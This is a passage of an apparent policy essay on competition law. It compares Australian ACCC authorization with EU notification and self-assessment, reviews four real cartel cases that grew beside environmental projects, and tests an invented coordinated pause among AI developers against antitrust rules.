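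The refused application came from Bakers Delight, a chain of franchised bakeries that wanted to build price tiers for promotional products into its new sales system. The ACCC thought this would limit the ability of individual bakeries, which knew their local markets, to make decisions that affected their survival.

The ACCC refuses few applications, which critics could take as a sign of leniency. Nagarajan's finding that consumer groups in her sample never secured a refusal after 1976 gives this view some support. The usual reply is that weak applications are rarely refused because applicants amend or withdraw them first.

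Some evidence supports the reply. The ACCC aims to publish 80 percent of its draft decisions within four months, but managed only about half in 2023–24, partly because some applicants changed their applications partway through and it had to consult again. The AdBlue manufacturers got a narrower approval than they had asked for. Juno, Celgene and Natco withdrew their patent settlement after an unfavorable draft decision, so a count of refusals would omit a case in which the ACCC's objection was decisive.

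The case of the Australian Energy Market Operator, which runs the country's main electricity and gas markets, is harder to interpret. The operator wanted to hold meetings with energy companies to coordinate the timing of maintenance, which would require sharing information. The ACCC proposed to refuse. The operator replied with more evidence, including examples of benefits that coordination had already produced, and explained that it also planned to use the meetings to manage emergencies. The ACCC then approved the plan, with conditions to address unequal access to information and anti-competitive behavior.

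A supporter of the system would say the draft refusal led to better evidence and a safer agreement, while a skeptic would say the ACCC changed its mind when the applicant pushed back. Both descriptions fit, and the ACCC itself called the draft decision finely balanced.

An applicant can also ask for more than it needs so that it has something to give up later. Amendments are therefore weak evidence that the ACCC is strict unless someone checks what the firms lost. In many cases, a researcher could do this from the public register by comparing the conduct in the original application with the conduct the ACCC approved. The comparison would still miss anything the firms dropped in private talks before applying.

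## Whether firms submit the agreements that matter

The ACCC can refuse or amend only the agreements that firms submit. If firms with harmless plans apply and firms with harmful ones don't, the regulator could review every application well and still miss most of the harm. Nobody knows how many agreements Australian firms have withheld. But European firms filed agreements with the Commission for four decades before self-assessment began, and those filings give some idea of which agreements firms choose to reveal.

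### How Regulation 17 worked

The countries that founded the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, decided in the 1950s to prohibit agreements that restrict competition, but they disagreed about the exceptions. Some wanted a public authority to approve each exception in advance, and others wanted any agreement that met certain conditions to be lawful automatically, as it is today. They compromised on treaty wording that allowed either, according to the European Commission's *White Paper on Modernisation of the Rules Implementing Articles 85 and 86* (1999), which proposed ending the notification system. The Council chose advance approval when it adopted Regulation 17 in 1962.

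The Commission had proposed that companies should have to report their agreements to get them approved, partly because it needed to learn what companies were doing. Its officials did not yet know much about markets or restrictive agreements, and the victims of cartels rarely thought of complaining to it. Italy and Luxembourg had no competition law at all.

Suppose the five heater makers had agreed on their tip-over switch in 1975. The full procedure had these steps:

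1. The makers notify the Commission of their agreement. Regulation 17 does not force them to, but for most kinds of agreement they cannot get an individual exemption otherwise. An agreement that needs an exemption and has none is void.
2. Once they have filed, they are immune from fines for the agreement unless the Commission withdraws the immunity.
3. The Commission investigates. Before it grants an exemption, it publishes a notice in its Official Journal so that outsiders can comment.
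4. It consults an advisory committee on the draft decision.
5. It adopts and publishes the decision. An exemption can reach back to the day the makers filed, but no further.

Only the Commission could grant an individual exemption. Once it opened proceedings, national competition authorities lost their power over the case, and national courts could suspend their own proceedings. A company facing a case before its national authority could therefore file its agreement with the Commission to obstruct that case.

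### The backlog and the comfort letters

In 1961 the Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body, warned that filings might overload the Commission with administrative work and keep it from seriously examining what agreements did. By 1967 the Commission had accumulated 37,450 cases. Even in 1998 it had only about 150 officials investigating mergers, restrictive agreements and abuses of dominance. Divided among that many officials, the 1967 backlog would have been about 250 cases each.

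The Commission reduced the backlog by announcing that the prohibition did not cover agreements with negligible effects and by adopting block exemptions for common types of agreement, such as exclusive distribution. From the early 1970s it also closed cases with comfort letters, in which a director in the competition department told the firms that, on the information available, their agreement either did not fall under the prohibition or qualified for exemption.

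Comfort letters were quick because the Commission skipped most of the procedure. It rarely published a notice before sending a letter, so outsiders usually had no chance to comment. The letters did not bind national courts, as the Court of Justice confirmed in 1980. By the late 1990s the Commission was sending 150 to 200 a year. It closed more than 90 percent of notifications informally, either by sending a letter or by shelving the file.

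The rules allowed for public consultation on the heater makers' filing, but the firms would probably have received only a letter, and their retailers would have heard nothing about it.

### What the filings caught

In more than 35 years, the Commission prohibited only nine notified agreements that nobody had complained about. Even if firms had filed nothing after 1967, that would be about one prohibition for every 4,000 cases.

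The European Commission took this as evidence that the notification system no longer detected serious infringements. It said firms almost never notified the worst restrictions. This is plausible, since the members of a secret cartel would have to hand their agreement to the authority that could prohibit it. But the White Paper does not count the cartels that officials found by other means, and the Commission was choosing figures to support a reform it wanted.

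The nine prohibitions may also undercount the harmful agreements that firms filed. They leave out any agreement that the firms changed or withdrew after an official objected, and any that the Commission prohibited after a customer or competitor complained. Other harmful agreements may have been among the thousands of files that no official had time to read properly.

The filings kept officials from looking for agreements that firms had not submitted. Between 1988 and 1998, the Commission opened only 13 percent of its new cases on its own initiative, and the rest came from notifications and complaints. It closed an average of 6 percent of cases with a formal decision.

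In *Trawling for Minnows*, published shortly before the White Paper, the economists Neven, Papandropoulos and Seabright (1998) compared EU decisions on agreements with economic research and asked whether the Commission's procedures were suited to carrying out a defensible policy. The title suggests that the system caught mainly unimportant agreements, which would fit the Commission's own description of its files.

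The Commission thought the system had been useful at first, because the filings gave it the cases from which it built a consistent set of rules. By 1999, lawyers could use those rules to assess most agreements themselves. This argument is weaker for a coordinated pause, because there are no earlier decisions on one.

When the Commission proposed abolishing advance approval, it made an exception for certain production joint ventures. Competitors invest heavily in these ventures and combine part of their operations, so an authority would find them hard to undo later. Regulation 1/2003 does not contain this exception.

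### Whether Australia has the same problem

The ACCC has nothing like the Commission's backlog. It receives few enough applications to read each one with some care.

The number of filings affects which rules are workable. The European Commission rejected a proposal to save the notification system by treating any agreement as exempt if the Commission did not oppose it within six months. It did so partly because it lacked the staff to handle large numbers of filings that way, and partly because such easy approval would have encouraged firms to file even more. Australia has a similar rule for authorization, which the ACCC can manage because few firms apply.

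Australian firms also have less reason to file as a precaution than European firms had, because applying is public and does not by itself protect them. European firms got immunity from fines just by filing, usually without publicity.

The nine European prohibitions are a poor guide to what the ACCC might catch, because Australia consults the public. They include only cases in which no one had complained, and outsiders in Europe rarely had a notice that might have prompted them to complain. A retailer's submission to the ACCC can serve much the same purpose as a complaint to the European Commission did.

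Overwork and secrecy may therefore explain why the Commission found so little in the agreements it received, but not why cartels did not submit theirs. Publicity could make cartels even less likely to do so, because a company might risk showing an awkward agreement to a busy official but not to its customers.

Dutch history shows that firms will report even blatant cartels if they expect no harm from doing so. *The Assessment of Agreements for which Temporary Antitrust Immunity is Sought* (Ozbugday, 2011) describes a 1956 law that required firms to report restrictive agreements to the Ministry of Economic Affairs, which kept a confidential register. The ministry could act only if it showed that an agreement was against the "general interest", and it enforced the law loosely. The register included around 270 agreements to fix prices and 245 to divide markets. Many other countries used cartel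 registers in the mid-twentieth century, and *Regulating Competition* collects case studies from more than a dozen.

In 1998 the Netherlands switched to a prohibition like the EU's, and firms could ask a new authority to exempt existing agreements. The authority received 1,100 requests by the deadline and took until 2004 to assess them. Some of the agreements were harmful. Ozbugday used a statistical model of the decisions to estimate a probability of about 76 percent that the authority would classify an agreement as anti-competitive, although it could still exempt such an agreement. Some of these firms had probably reported their agreements to the ministry years earlier, so they would have had little to gain from hiding them.

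The Dutch evidence strongly suggests that firms sometimes file harmful agreements. But the old register attracted so many partly because the government took little action against them, so the filings did little to help customers. Australia, by contrast, asks firms to reveal the same kind of agreement to a stricter regulator and to the public.

### How selective filing affects the review

If the worst agreements stay hidden, a regulator may also become less suspicious of the ones it receives. Ozbugday sets out a rule for deciding when an authority should oppose an agreement. It should do so if

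*P(harmful | evidence) × L₂ > P(beneficial | evidence) × L₁*

where *L₂* is the loss from wrongly approving a harmful agreement and *L₁* is the loss from wrongly opposing a beneficial one. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an agreement is harmful depend on the evidence and on how common harmful agreements are among those the authority sees:

*odds after the evidence = odds before × how many times likelier the evidence is if the agreement is harmful*

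To take an invented case, suppose the ACCC notices that several applicants plan to launch on the same day, and that such a plan is four times as likely with a harmful agreement as with a beneficial one. If 5 of every 100 applications are harmful, this observation raises the probability that the agreement is harmful from 5 percent to about 17 percent. If half of all applications are harmful, it raises the probability from 50 percent to 80 percent.

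A regulator used to honest applicants would therefore have good reason to accept an innocent explanation for the shared date, which helps the rare dishonest applicant. Placing the burden of proof on applicants reduces this danger, but only if something makes the officials doubtful.

### Economic models of the 2004 change

In *European competition policy modernization*, Loss, Malavolti and colleagues (2008) model the move to self-assessment as a choice about when to check agreements, given that authorities make mistakes. They find that checking agreements afterwards is best when the authority is unlikely to make an error, and a notification system is best when errors are likely. If the authority expects a type of agreement to be very beneficial or very harmful, it does better with a blanket rule, either a block exemption or an outright ban.

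*European Competition Policy Modernization* (Loss, Malavolti and colleagues, 2005) had presented this as a theoretical justification for the 2004 reform. An earlier paper by the same economists, *Competition Policy and Agreements Between Firms* (Bergès-Sennou, Loss and colleagues), argues that a better understanding of markets could justify the reform. That agrees with the Commission's view that it had needed notifications while the law was new and could do without them once the rules were clear.

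An invented example, much simpler than their model, shows why accuracy could matter so much. In it, a harmful agreement would earn its members €10 million and a harmless one €3 million. Under self-assessment, the authority investigates 15 percent of agreements and imposes a €100 million fine whenever it condemns one.

| | Accurate authority | Inaccurate authority |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of condemning a harmful agreement it investigates | 90% | 60% |
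| Chance of condemning a harmless agreement it investigates | 2% | 30% |
| Expected fine for a harmful agreement | €13.5 million | €9 million |
| Expected fine for a harmless agreement | €0.3 million | €4.5 million |

The accurate authority leaves the harmless agreement alone and deters the harmful one, because the expected fine is larger than the gain. With the inaccurate authority, the firms go ahead with the harmful agreement and give up the harmless one.

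If the inaccurate authority reviewed agreements in advance instead, firms whose agreement was mistakenly refused would lose the agreement but pay no fine. They would therefore risk less by proposing a useful agreement. The authority would approve 70 percent of the harmless agreements and stop 60 percent of the harmful ones, if firms filed them.

It is a large assumption that firms will submit the agreements that matter. Loss and colleagues describe the old EU system as mandatory notification, but under Regulation 17 a firm could choose not to notify if it was willing to do without an exemption. A secret cartel does not plan to enforce its agreement in court, so it loses little if the agreement is void.

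An authority would probably have a high chance of error in judging something as new as a coordinated pause, so this reasoning favors advance review there. The chance of error would be lower for a routine joint purchasing agreement, so self-assessment suits it better.

Other models examine whether firms would obey the law under self-assessment. Will and Schmidtchen (2008), in *Fighting cartels*, find four possible kinds of outcome, including one with zero compliance and one in which firms fully comply and the Commission makes no errors. The Commission could in principle achieve the latter. *On the Effectiveness of European Cartel Law Enforcement (Council Regulation 1/2003)* simulated the same kinds of outcome, allowing for uncertainty about how the system works in practice, and found that zero compliance "dominates the picture".

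*Preventing Innovative Cooperations*, by contrast, finds in its model that the 2004 reform reduces firms' incentive to form cartels, but that legal uncertainty may also stop firms from cooperating on innovation. The models thus differ on how well self-assessment deters collusion, and they cannot show how many firms comply in practice.

### An invented example of selective filing

The number of harmful agreements a regulator catches depends heavily on the share that firms file. Suppose competitors in some country make 20 harmful agreements and file 30 percent of them, or six. If the regulator's review, including public consultation, catches 60 percent of those six, it catches fewer than four of the original 20. These figures are invented and do not estimate how Australia performs.

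The firms file six agreements. On average the regulator exposes 3.6 of them before they operate and wrongly approves the other 2.4, which gain legal protection. The remaining 14 never reach it. Other filing rates give these results:

| Share filed | Exposed in advance | Wrongly protected | Never filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 0.8 | 18 |
| 30% | 3.6 | 2.4 | 14 |
| 60% | 7.2 | 4.8 | 8 |
| 90% | 10.8 | 7.2 | 2 |

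At a filing rate of 30 percent, even a perfect review would expose only six of the 20 harmful agreements. If firms filed 60 percent and the review got no better, the regulator would expose twice as many, but it would also mistakenly authorize twice as many, and customers cannot sue over authorized conduct. Expiry dates limit the damage. If the 2.4 harmful agreements authorized at the 30 percent filing rate came up for renewal, and a second review had the same chance of catching each one, about one would be authorized again.

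Under self-assessment, officials review none of the 20 agreements in advance, though investigators find some later. If investigators eventually catch 15 percent of unprotected agreements, they would find three of the 20 under self-assessment. Under authorization, they would find 2.1 of the 14 unfiled agreements and the regulator would expose another 3.6 in advance, for a total of 5.7.

More generally, if *f* is the share of harmful agreements that firms file, *r* is the chance that the review catches one, and *d* is the chance that investigators catch one later, authorization exposes this many more:

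*20 × f × (r − d)*

In the example this is 20 × 0.3 × 0.45, or 2.7. Advance filing exposes more agreements in total as long as the review is more likely to catch a filed agreement than investigators would be later. This holds however few firms file, but the advantage is smaller when fewer do.

The formula assumes that reviewing applications takes no resources away from investigations, which was not true of the Commission. Suppose firms file only one of the 20 harmful agreements, along with thousands of harmless ones, and reviewers have a 10 percent chance of spotting it. Because the filings occupy so many officials, investigators catch only 10 percent of the other 19. Review and investigation together then expose two harmful agreements on average, one fewer than under self-assessment. The Commission made roughly this argument for ending the notification system. The argument would be weaker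 against the ACCC, which does not have thousands of harmless applications to read.

### What would persuade firms to file

Firms with a harmful agreement will compare filing with staying silent. Suppose again that the agreement would earn them €10 million and that they would pay a €100 million fine if caught operating it without approval. If investigators have a 5 percent chance of catching them, staying silent earns them €5 million on average. If they file, they have a 40 percent chance of wrongly getting approval, and if the regulator refuses, they drop the agreement and pay no fine. Filing therefore earns them €4 million on average, so they will stay silent.

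If the chance of getting caught rises to 8 percent, keeping the agreement secret is worth only €2 million and the firms do better to file. So the regulator can get more applications by investigating cartels more effectively. Leniency may help in the same way, because each member of a secret agreement has to worry that another will report it.

A stricter review discourages firms from filing harmful agreements. If the regulator caught 90 percent of the harmful agreements it received, filing would be worth only €1 million, and firms would not file unless investigators had more than a 9 percent chance of catching them. A regulator that improves its review without improving its investigations may therefore receive fewer of the agreements it most needs to review.

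Wider advertising would bring in some firms that have never heard of the process, but most of them would probably have nothing to hide. A lower fee would also help small applicants more than it would encourage cartels to apply.

A law could require firms to file certain agreements and penalize firms that keep them secret. The Dutch register shows that many firms may comply when they expect lenient treatment, but not whether they would comply if they expected strict treatment. Firms could still file a written agreement and leave out what they had settled in conversation.

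When an agreement has a public purpose, this kind of partial filing may matter more than not filing at all. The heater makers might gladly file their safety standard but leave out the launch date. Authorization would then not protect the date, so a careful lawyer would have a reason to disclose it, but only if the lawyer thought somebody might find out. AI developers would have a strong reason to seek approval for a coordinated pause, because they could hardly pause in secret and would want to enforce the agreement against each other. They would gain much less by filing a private understanding about who releases the first model afterwards.

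## Cartels that grew beside public-interest agreements

The heater makers are invented, but detergent makers and car makers have faced similar accusations. In four cases since 2008, competition authorities in Europe and Australia have accused companies of colluding while working together on an environmental problem.

Four cases cannot show how often this happens. They are known only because an authority took action, so they leave out undiscovered cartels, any cartels that public consultation prevented, and environmental projects that never led to a cartel. But they do show whether an outsider could have found each restriction in a document. One was in a written proposal that the companies discussed but never agreed to, and a regulator or customer could have read it if the companies had applied for authorization. The others arose in meetings and private conversations, which a filing would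 probably not have mentioned.

### Laundry detergents in Europe

In the early 2000s, European detergent makers were trying, through their trade association, to make washing powder lighter and use less packaging. The association already had some experience with environmental programs. Its code for 1997 to 2001 looks harmless on paper. The European Commission describes it as aiming to cut the weight of detergent and of packaging by 10 percent per person.

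Shoppers may expect to pay less for a smaller box, though. Procter & Gamble, Unilever and Henkel agreed not to lower their prices when the boxes shrank. They also agreed to protect their market shares, and later to raise prices, according to Joaquín Almunia, then the EU's competition commissioner (Branna, 2011).

The cartel operated from January 2002 to March 2005. It began under the notification system and continued for ten months after self-assessment replaced it, so neither system prevented it. If the companies had notified the Commission of their environmental program, officials would have read about powder and cardboard, not about price coordination. The Independent quotes the Commission's conclusion that the environmental goal "did not require them to co-ordinate prices".

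Henkel discovered the conduct in an internal audit and reported it in 2008, according to the law firm Constantine Cannon's *Europeans Engage In A Little Spring Cleaning*. Officials inspected several detergent producers that June (European Commission, *Antitrust* (2008)). The cartel, which had covered eight countries, had ended three years earlier. In April 2011 the Commission fined Procter & Gamble €211.2 million and Unilever €104 million, after a 10 percent reduction for admitting the facts (Agence Europe, *Procter & Gamble and Unilever are fined* (2011)). Henkel paid no fine because it had reported the cartel.

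The Commission traced the start of the cartel to the environmental program, but the companies may not have needed the program to collude. Autorité de la concurrence's *Laundry detergents cartel* (2011), a French competition decision, imposed fines of €367.9 million for a separate cartel that ran in France from 1997 to 2004 and included the same three companies. The three were therefore already colluding in one country when the wider cartel began. The program may have given them a convenient new reason to meet, rather than drawing them into collusion for the first time.

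### Concentrated detergents in Australia

The Australian case is much closer to the heater example, because the written proposal included a common date.

By early 2008, Colgate-Palmolive, Unilever and PZ Cussons were each planning to replace their washing powders with "ultra concentrates", which clean as well with half the dose. Together they sold about 80 percent of Australia's laundry detergent. The new powders would cut ingredient, packaging and transport costs and reduce waste. But a company that switched first could lose customers to the others, because a shopper who saw a small box beside a large one at the same price might well choose the large one.

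Colgate wanted everyone to switch at once, and at a meeting in January 2008 it asked the supermarket chain Woolworths to lead the change, as Walmart had done in the United States. In its slides for the meeting, Colgate warned that a gradual switch would bring "permanent price reductions to encourage trial" and reduce the value of the national detergent market by A$146 million over five years. The slides appear in the agreed facts attached to the Federal Court of Australia's decision in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Colgate-Palmolive Pty Ltd (No 2)* (2016).

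Woolworths would not force its suppliers to switch. In March, Colgate took a "sustainability initiative" to Accord, the industry association. Participants would convert all their detergents by an agreed date in 2009 and put a common logo on the ones that complied. In the proposal, Colgate admitted to "imposing a temporary constraint on market players" but maintained that competition would be as strong as ever. Accord sent a similar version to the other manufacturers in April without telling them Colgate had written it.

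The companies' lawyers then did roughly what European lawyers do under self-assessment, and they disagreed. Cussons's outside lawyer thought a joint promise to withdraw the old powders might be an illegal restriction of supply. He advised the company that its managers could attend Accord's meetings but should agree to nothing. Unilever's general counsel also considered the original proposal anti-competitive. Accord's law firm reviewed a revised version and saw no such problem.

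At a meeting in August, Cussons refused to commit to converting all its products by a certain date. A Unilever manager complained afterwards that five lawyers from Accord and the other companies had attended and none of them understood the legal risk. She suspected that Cussons was using the risk as an excuse.

### Whether the detergent makers sought authorization

The judgments record no application for authorization, though the companies had discussed approaching the ACCC since April. The best account is in the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Colgate-Palmolive Pty Ltd (No 4)* (2017). On September 29, 2008, representatives of Accord met John Martin, an ACCC commissioner, and described the scheme as a "labelling initiative". According to a note by Accord's lawyer, Martin replied that the companies would probably need authorization if the scheme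 required them to abandon existing products.

Eleven days later, the companies met again. Colgate no longer supported even a labeling scheme, and the others could not agree on one without Colgate. Accord concluded that it had nothing for the ACCC to authorize.

Martin had identified the most serious restriction in a scheme that Accord presented as being about labels. This is good evidence that an informal talk with a regulator can help. But the public learned of the conversation only because the ACCC later sued and the lawyer's note became evidence.

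If Accord had applied for authorization, the companies would have struggled to show a net public benefit, since the ACCC does not count benefits that would occur anyway. Colgate later accepted that it would probably have switched in early 2009 without an industry-wide move, and that it could have reduced customers' confusion with advertising and notices in shops. It might not have volunteered either fact in an application.

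In a public consultation, the big retailers would probably not have objected. Woolworths knew about the common date and liked it because it wanted to avoid confusing customers and to rearrange its shelves only once. Objections would have had to come from consumer groups, smaller shops or a manufacturer that wanted to keep selling the old powder. The retailers that sell the heaters might likewise prefer to receive all the new models in the same week.

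### The joint launch and the trial

The scheme had collapsed, but in early March 2009 all three companies' new powders were on sale in the main supermarkets, and the companies stopped supplying most of the old powders to those stores. In December 2013 the ACCC sued Colgate, its sales director Paul Ansell, Cussons and Woolworths. It did not sue Unilever, apparently because Unilever had applied for immunity.

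Colgate admitted in 2016 that it had reached an understanding with Unilever and Cussons through meetings, phone calls and correspondence. Under that understanding, the three would not supply the new powders until about February 2009 and would stop supplying the old ones then. The court ordered Colgate to pay A$12 million. Woolworths admitted that it had been knowingly concerned in the suppliers' conduct and had to pay A$9 million, according to the ACCC's *Appeal in laundry detergent cartel case unsuccessful*.

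Cussons denied the allegations and won, because Justice Wigney found that the ACCC had not proved that Cussons was party to any such understanding. The timing had an innocent explanation, since the supermarkets reviewed their whole detergent range in about February each year and a supplier that missed the review might have to wait until the next one. Cussons's staff were also still holding "war gaming" sessions in October and November 2008 to work out what their competitors might do, which the judge thought would have been unnecessary if the companies had already agreed.

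The failed environmental scheme made the evidence harder to interpret. In July 2008 an internal Cussons paper attributed the timing of the launch to "collaborative advice and agreement to launch between Colgate, Unilever and PZC", which reads like an admission of collusion. The judge inferred that it referred to the unsuccessful discussions at Accord. A company with no legitimate project would have found the phrase harder to explain.

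The ACCC appealed and lost again in the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Colgate-Palmolive Pty Ltd* (2019). Colgate's admissions bound only Colgate, which led to the odd result that it paid a penalty for an understanding with Cussons that was never proved against Cussons. The ACCC had evidence of a simultaneous launch, along with a written proposal and witnesses from Unilever, but still could not prove its case against Cussons. If the companies had sought authorization, they would have had to justify the common launch date themselves.

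In October 2017 the Australian Parliament prohibited concerted practices that substantially lessen competition. The prohibition may help the ACCC in cases where companies coordinate without reaching an understanding, but it came too late to apply to the detergent case.

### The conversations about prices

Colgate also admitted to a separate understanding with Unilever that no company would have submitted for authorization. During 2008, Ansell told Unilever about Colgate's planned price increases. Unilever raised its list prices on November 10, and Colgate raised its own a week later. The court ordered Colgate to pay another A$6 million and barred Ansell from managing companies for seven years.

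Ansell had not represented Colgate at Accord, so he did not meet his Unilever contacts through the environmental scheme. But he was discussing the new powders with them as well. On August 7, 2008, Peter Campbell of Unilever phoned him to ask when Colgate would prefer to launch. This was seven weeks after European officials inspected detergent makers on suspicion of running a cartel.

Colgate had an extensive competition law compliance program at the time, and its senior managers did not know the nature and extent of Ansell's communications with Campbell. Neither a lawyer carefully assessing the sustainability proposal nor a retailer reading it on a public register would have found anything in it about these price increases.

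### Diesel exhaust

BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, held regular technical meetings about cleaning diesel exhaust. Their systems injected AdBlue, a urea fluid, into the exhaust to remove harmful nitrogen oxides. Using more AdBlue cleans the exhaust better but requires a larger tank or more frequent refills.

From June 2009 to October 2014, the companies coordinated the size of their AdBlue tanks and how far a car could travel between AdBlue refills, according to the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021). They also exchanged assumptions about how much AdBlue an average car would use. IAAF's *European Commission fines car manufacturers 875 million for restricting competition* reproduces the Commission's account that they colluded to avoid competing on cleaning exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do it.

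Daimler reported the conduct and received immunity. In July 2021 the Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million (Bristows' *European Commission requires diesel car makers to clean up their act* (2021)). The Commission had also accused the companies of restricting competition on particle filters for petrol cars, but dropped that allegation because it considered the evidence insufficient, as the law firm Ashurst explains.

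According to DieselNet, a site that covers diesel emissions, this was the first EU cartel decision based solely on a restriction of technical development. The companies had colluded to do no more than the law required, without fixing prices or dividing up customers. AI developers could do the same with a common safety test if each told the others that it intended to pass the test and do no more.

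On the day of the decision, Olivier Guersent, the head of the Commission's competition department, wrote a letter listing eight other areas of cooperation between the companies that the department saw no reason to investigate further. The companies could standardize the opening through which drivers add AdBlue, because drivers could then use any bottle or pump. They could set joint quality requirements for parts, because each company remained free to demand more. They could also plan a network of refill stations if they shared their data only in anonymous, aggregated form.

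The letter is a good guide to separating useful technical cooperation from collusion, but it came 12 years after the collusion began. A guidance letter in 2009 would have been useful only if the companies had mentioned the tanks in their request.

### Recycling old cars

The longest of these cartels, which concerned the recycling of end-of-life cars, ran from May 2002 to September 2017, according to Reuters' *VW, Stellantis and other carmakers hit with US$495mil EU cartel fine* (2025). Among other things, the car makers agreed not to compete in advertising on how recyclable their cars were. Their trade association, ACEA, organized meetings and contacts between them.

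An outsider would have trouble noticing an agreement between competitors not to mention something in their advertising. A shopkeeper may wonder why five new heaters arrive in the same week, but few people wonder why a car advertisement doesn't mention recycling.

European and British officials raided the companies on March 15, 2022 (K&L Gates' *Brussels Regulatory Brief* (2025)), more than four years after the cartel ended. On April 1, 2025, the European Commission fined 15 manufacturers and ACEA about €458 million. Mercedes-Benz avoided a €35 million fine by revealing the cartel (Agence Europe's *European Commission fines 15 car manufacturers and ACEA €458 million*). The British authority also imposed fines of about £77 million for similar conduct in the United Kingdom (Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter* (2025)).

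The European Environmental Bureau's *Car recycling cartel exposed, NGOs demand accountability and transparency* blamed a lack of transparency in how the industry handles old cars. The environmental campaigners making this complaint were also lobbying for stricter recycling rules at the time, but it seems fair, because for 15 years the people who cared most about recycling had no public document that disclosed the agreement.

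### What a filing would have revealed

The four cases involve five restrictions because the Australian detergent makers were accused of a joint switch and two of them also shared price information.

| Case | Restriction | Would a filing have shown it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU detergents | Coordinated prices and protected market shares | No, it was outside the environmental program |
| Australian detergents, joint switch | Common date for introducing new powders and withdrawing old ones | Yes, Colgate's written proposal included it |
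| Australian detergents, prices | Advance information about price increases | No, it passed privately between the companies |
| Car emissions | Coordinated tank sizes and refill ranges | Only if the companies had included these technical details |
| Vehicle recycling | No competition in advertising on recycling | Probably not, it arose in meetings and contacts |

Colgate's written proposal asked its competitors to switch jointly to concentrated detergent because the scheme could not work unless they withdrew their old powders too. A proposal for a coordinated pause would likewise have to ask competitors to take part. The price agreements, by contrast, added nothing to the environmental projects, and the companies had good reason to keep them out of any document about those projects.

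The car emissions case is the hardest to classify. Tank size is an ordinary engineering detail, and the companies might have listed it in a technical annex without thinking it needed an explanation. An engineer from an environmental group might have asked why competing cars should all have similar tanks, but most other readers would have overlooked the detail.

If the car makers had needed authorization, the ACCC could have required them to submit the minutes of their technical meetings, as it did with the soft plastics taskforce. Engineers who considered tank sizes a routine topic might have recorded them in those minutes.

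### Leniency and the long wait for a penalty

In all four cases, one of the companies involved cooperated with the authorities in return for immunity, or apparently did so. Public consultation did not help expose any of the cartels.

| Case | Period of the conduct | Company that came forward | First penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU detergents | January 2002 to March 2005 | Henkel | April 2011 |
| Australian detergents | 2008 to 2009 | Unilever, apparently | April 2016 |
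| Car emissions | June 2009 to October 2014 | Daimler | July 2021 |
| Vehicle recycling | May 2002 to September 2017 | Mercedes-Benz | April 2025 |

Leniency can expose agreements that no filing mentions, because the informant took part in them. Henkel escaped a fine in the European detergent case, while Unilever paid €104 million. In Australia, Unilever was apparently the informant, and Colgate paid a penalty. Mercedes-Benz (formerly Daimler) escaped fines in both car cases.

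Even with leniency, the first penalty came between about eight and almost 23 years after the conduct began. All three European cartels had ended at least two years before the inspections, so the investigations could punish the companies and perhaps deter others, but came too late to prevent the harm to customers.

A company also has to know that it has something to report. Henkel found out through an internal audit, three years after the cartel had ended. If the heater engineers think of their shared launch date as good planning, they have no reason to mention it to a lawyer, and none of the five companies will apply for leniency. The car emissions case is somewhat encouraging, since Daimler reported an arrangement on tank size, but only after the companies had sold diesel cars under it for years.

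## One coordinated pause examined under both systems

Three invented companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, sell the most capable AI models on the market. They want to be able to stop together if one of them builds something dangerous, so they draft an agreement modeled on Alaga and Schuett's scheme and add two clauses at the end:

1. The companies share the tests they use to look for dangerous capabilities, along with the results.
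2. A company whose model fails a test notifies the other two within 48 hours.
3. All three then stop developing and releasing similar models until an auditor, whom they hire jointly, clears them to restart.
4. Every three months, each company sends the others its training schedule and planned release dates.
5. Smaller developers can join for $20 million a year. Members can advertise that the auditor has certified their models.

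The safety teams wrote the first three clauses. An operations manager at Birch added the fourth because she wanted to know which models a pause might affect. A pause could delay better models, just as the heater makers' launch date delayed safer heaters.

Clause 5 matters because a small developer that pays to have its own work stopped would also get the certificate. If banks and government departments start to insist on certified models, a developer without $20 million to spare will lose them as customers.

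The companies also have an understanding that is not in the text. At the dinner after the signing, the sales directors of Alder and Birch agree that Alder will release first after any pause and Birch will wait a month.

### Self-assessment by the developers' lawyers

Under EU self-assessment, the companies' own lawyers review the agreement before it takes effect, and probably nobody else does.

The lawyers can deal with the first two clauses in an afternoon. A test of whether a model helps people make nerve agents reveals little about its developer's future prices or release dates. A failure notice only has to identify the danger and the kind of model, so the lawyers add a sentence forbidding any mention of dates.

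A competent lawyer would also remove clause 4. Exchanging schedules is not indispensable, because the companies could send them to the auditor, who could work out which models a pause covers without disclosing the schedules to anyone else. These lawyers can read clause 4 in the agreement, whereas the heater makers' lawyer might never have heard about the October date.

They could more easily overlook the fee, because they hear from the people who set it, not from anyone who would have to pay it. A careful lawyer would ask how much the auditor's work costs. If certifying a small developer costs $1 million, the other $19 million of the fee does nothing for safety.

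The pause itself is the hardest part. It limits output, so the lawyers have to consider that an authority might treat it as a restriction by object. The companies would then need to meet all four Article 101(3) conditions, and they would have trouble with each.

The agreement has to promote technical or economic progress, and a pause delays it. The lawyers would argue that a model nobody can use to make weapons is a better product. They would also have to explain why it is indispensable for Cedar to stop work on a model that has passed every test, and why all three must wait for each other when the auditor could clear them one by one. As for remaining competition, the three would still compete with the models they already sell, but for a few months only smaller developers would be trying to bring out a better one.

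Consumers must also get a fair share of the benefit. Suppose the pause lasts three months and a subscriber would have valued the better model at an extra €5 a month, so that waiting costs €15. If the lawyers value a life at €3 million, the pause makes up for this loss when it lowers the subscriber's own risk of death by at least

*€15 ÷ €3,000,000 = 0.000005*

or 5 in a million. Someone who believes that AI could kill millions of people would expect any sensible pause to achieve that, while someone who thinks the danger is imaginary would put the reduction at zero. The heater makers could settle such a disagreement with fire statistics, but the developers have no past catastrophes to count.

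Alder's lawyer might therefore advise signing and Cedar's might advise against it, both in good faith. Neither would know about the dinner.

### A guidance letter from the Commission

If the companies ask for a guidance letter, Commission officials will read all five clauses. The Commission would probably object to clause 4 and might object to the fee, because it set conditions on openness and on sharing information when it answered the car makers' licensing group. It could raise both points in a confidential talk before the companies filed anything.

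The Commission also employs people who follow AI closely. Its AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI Act, briefed an advisory forum in November 2026 on new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents at the time. Competition officials could presumably ask these colleagues whether a danger threshold made sense.

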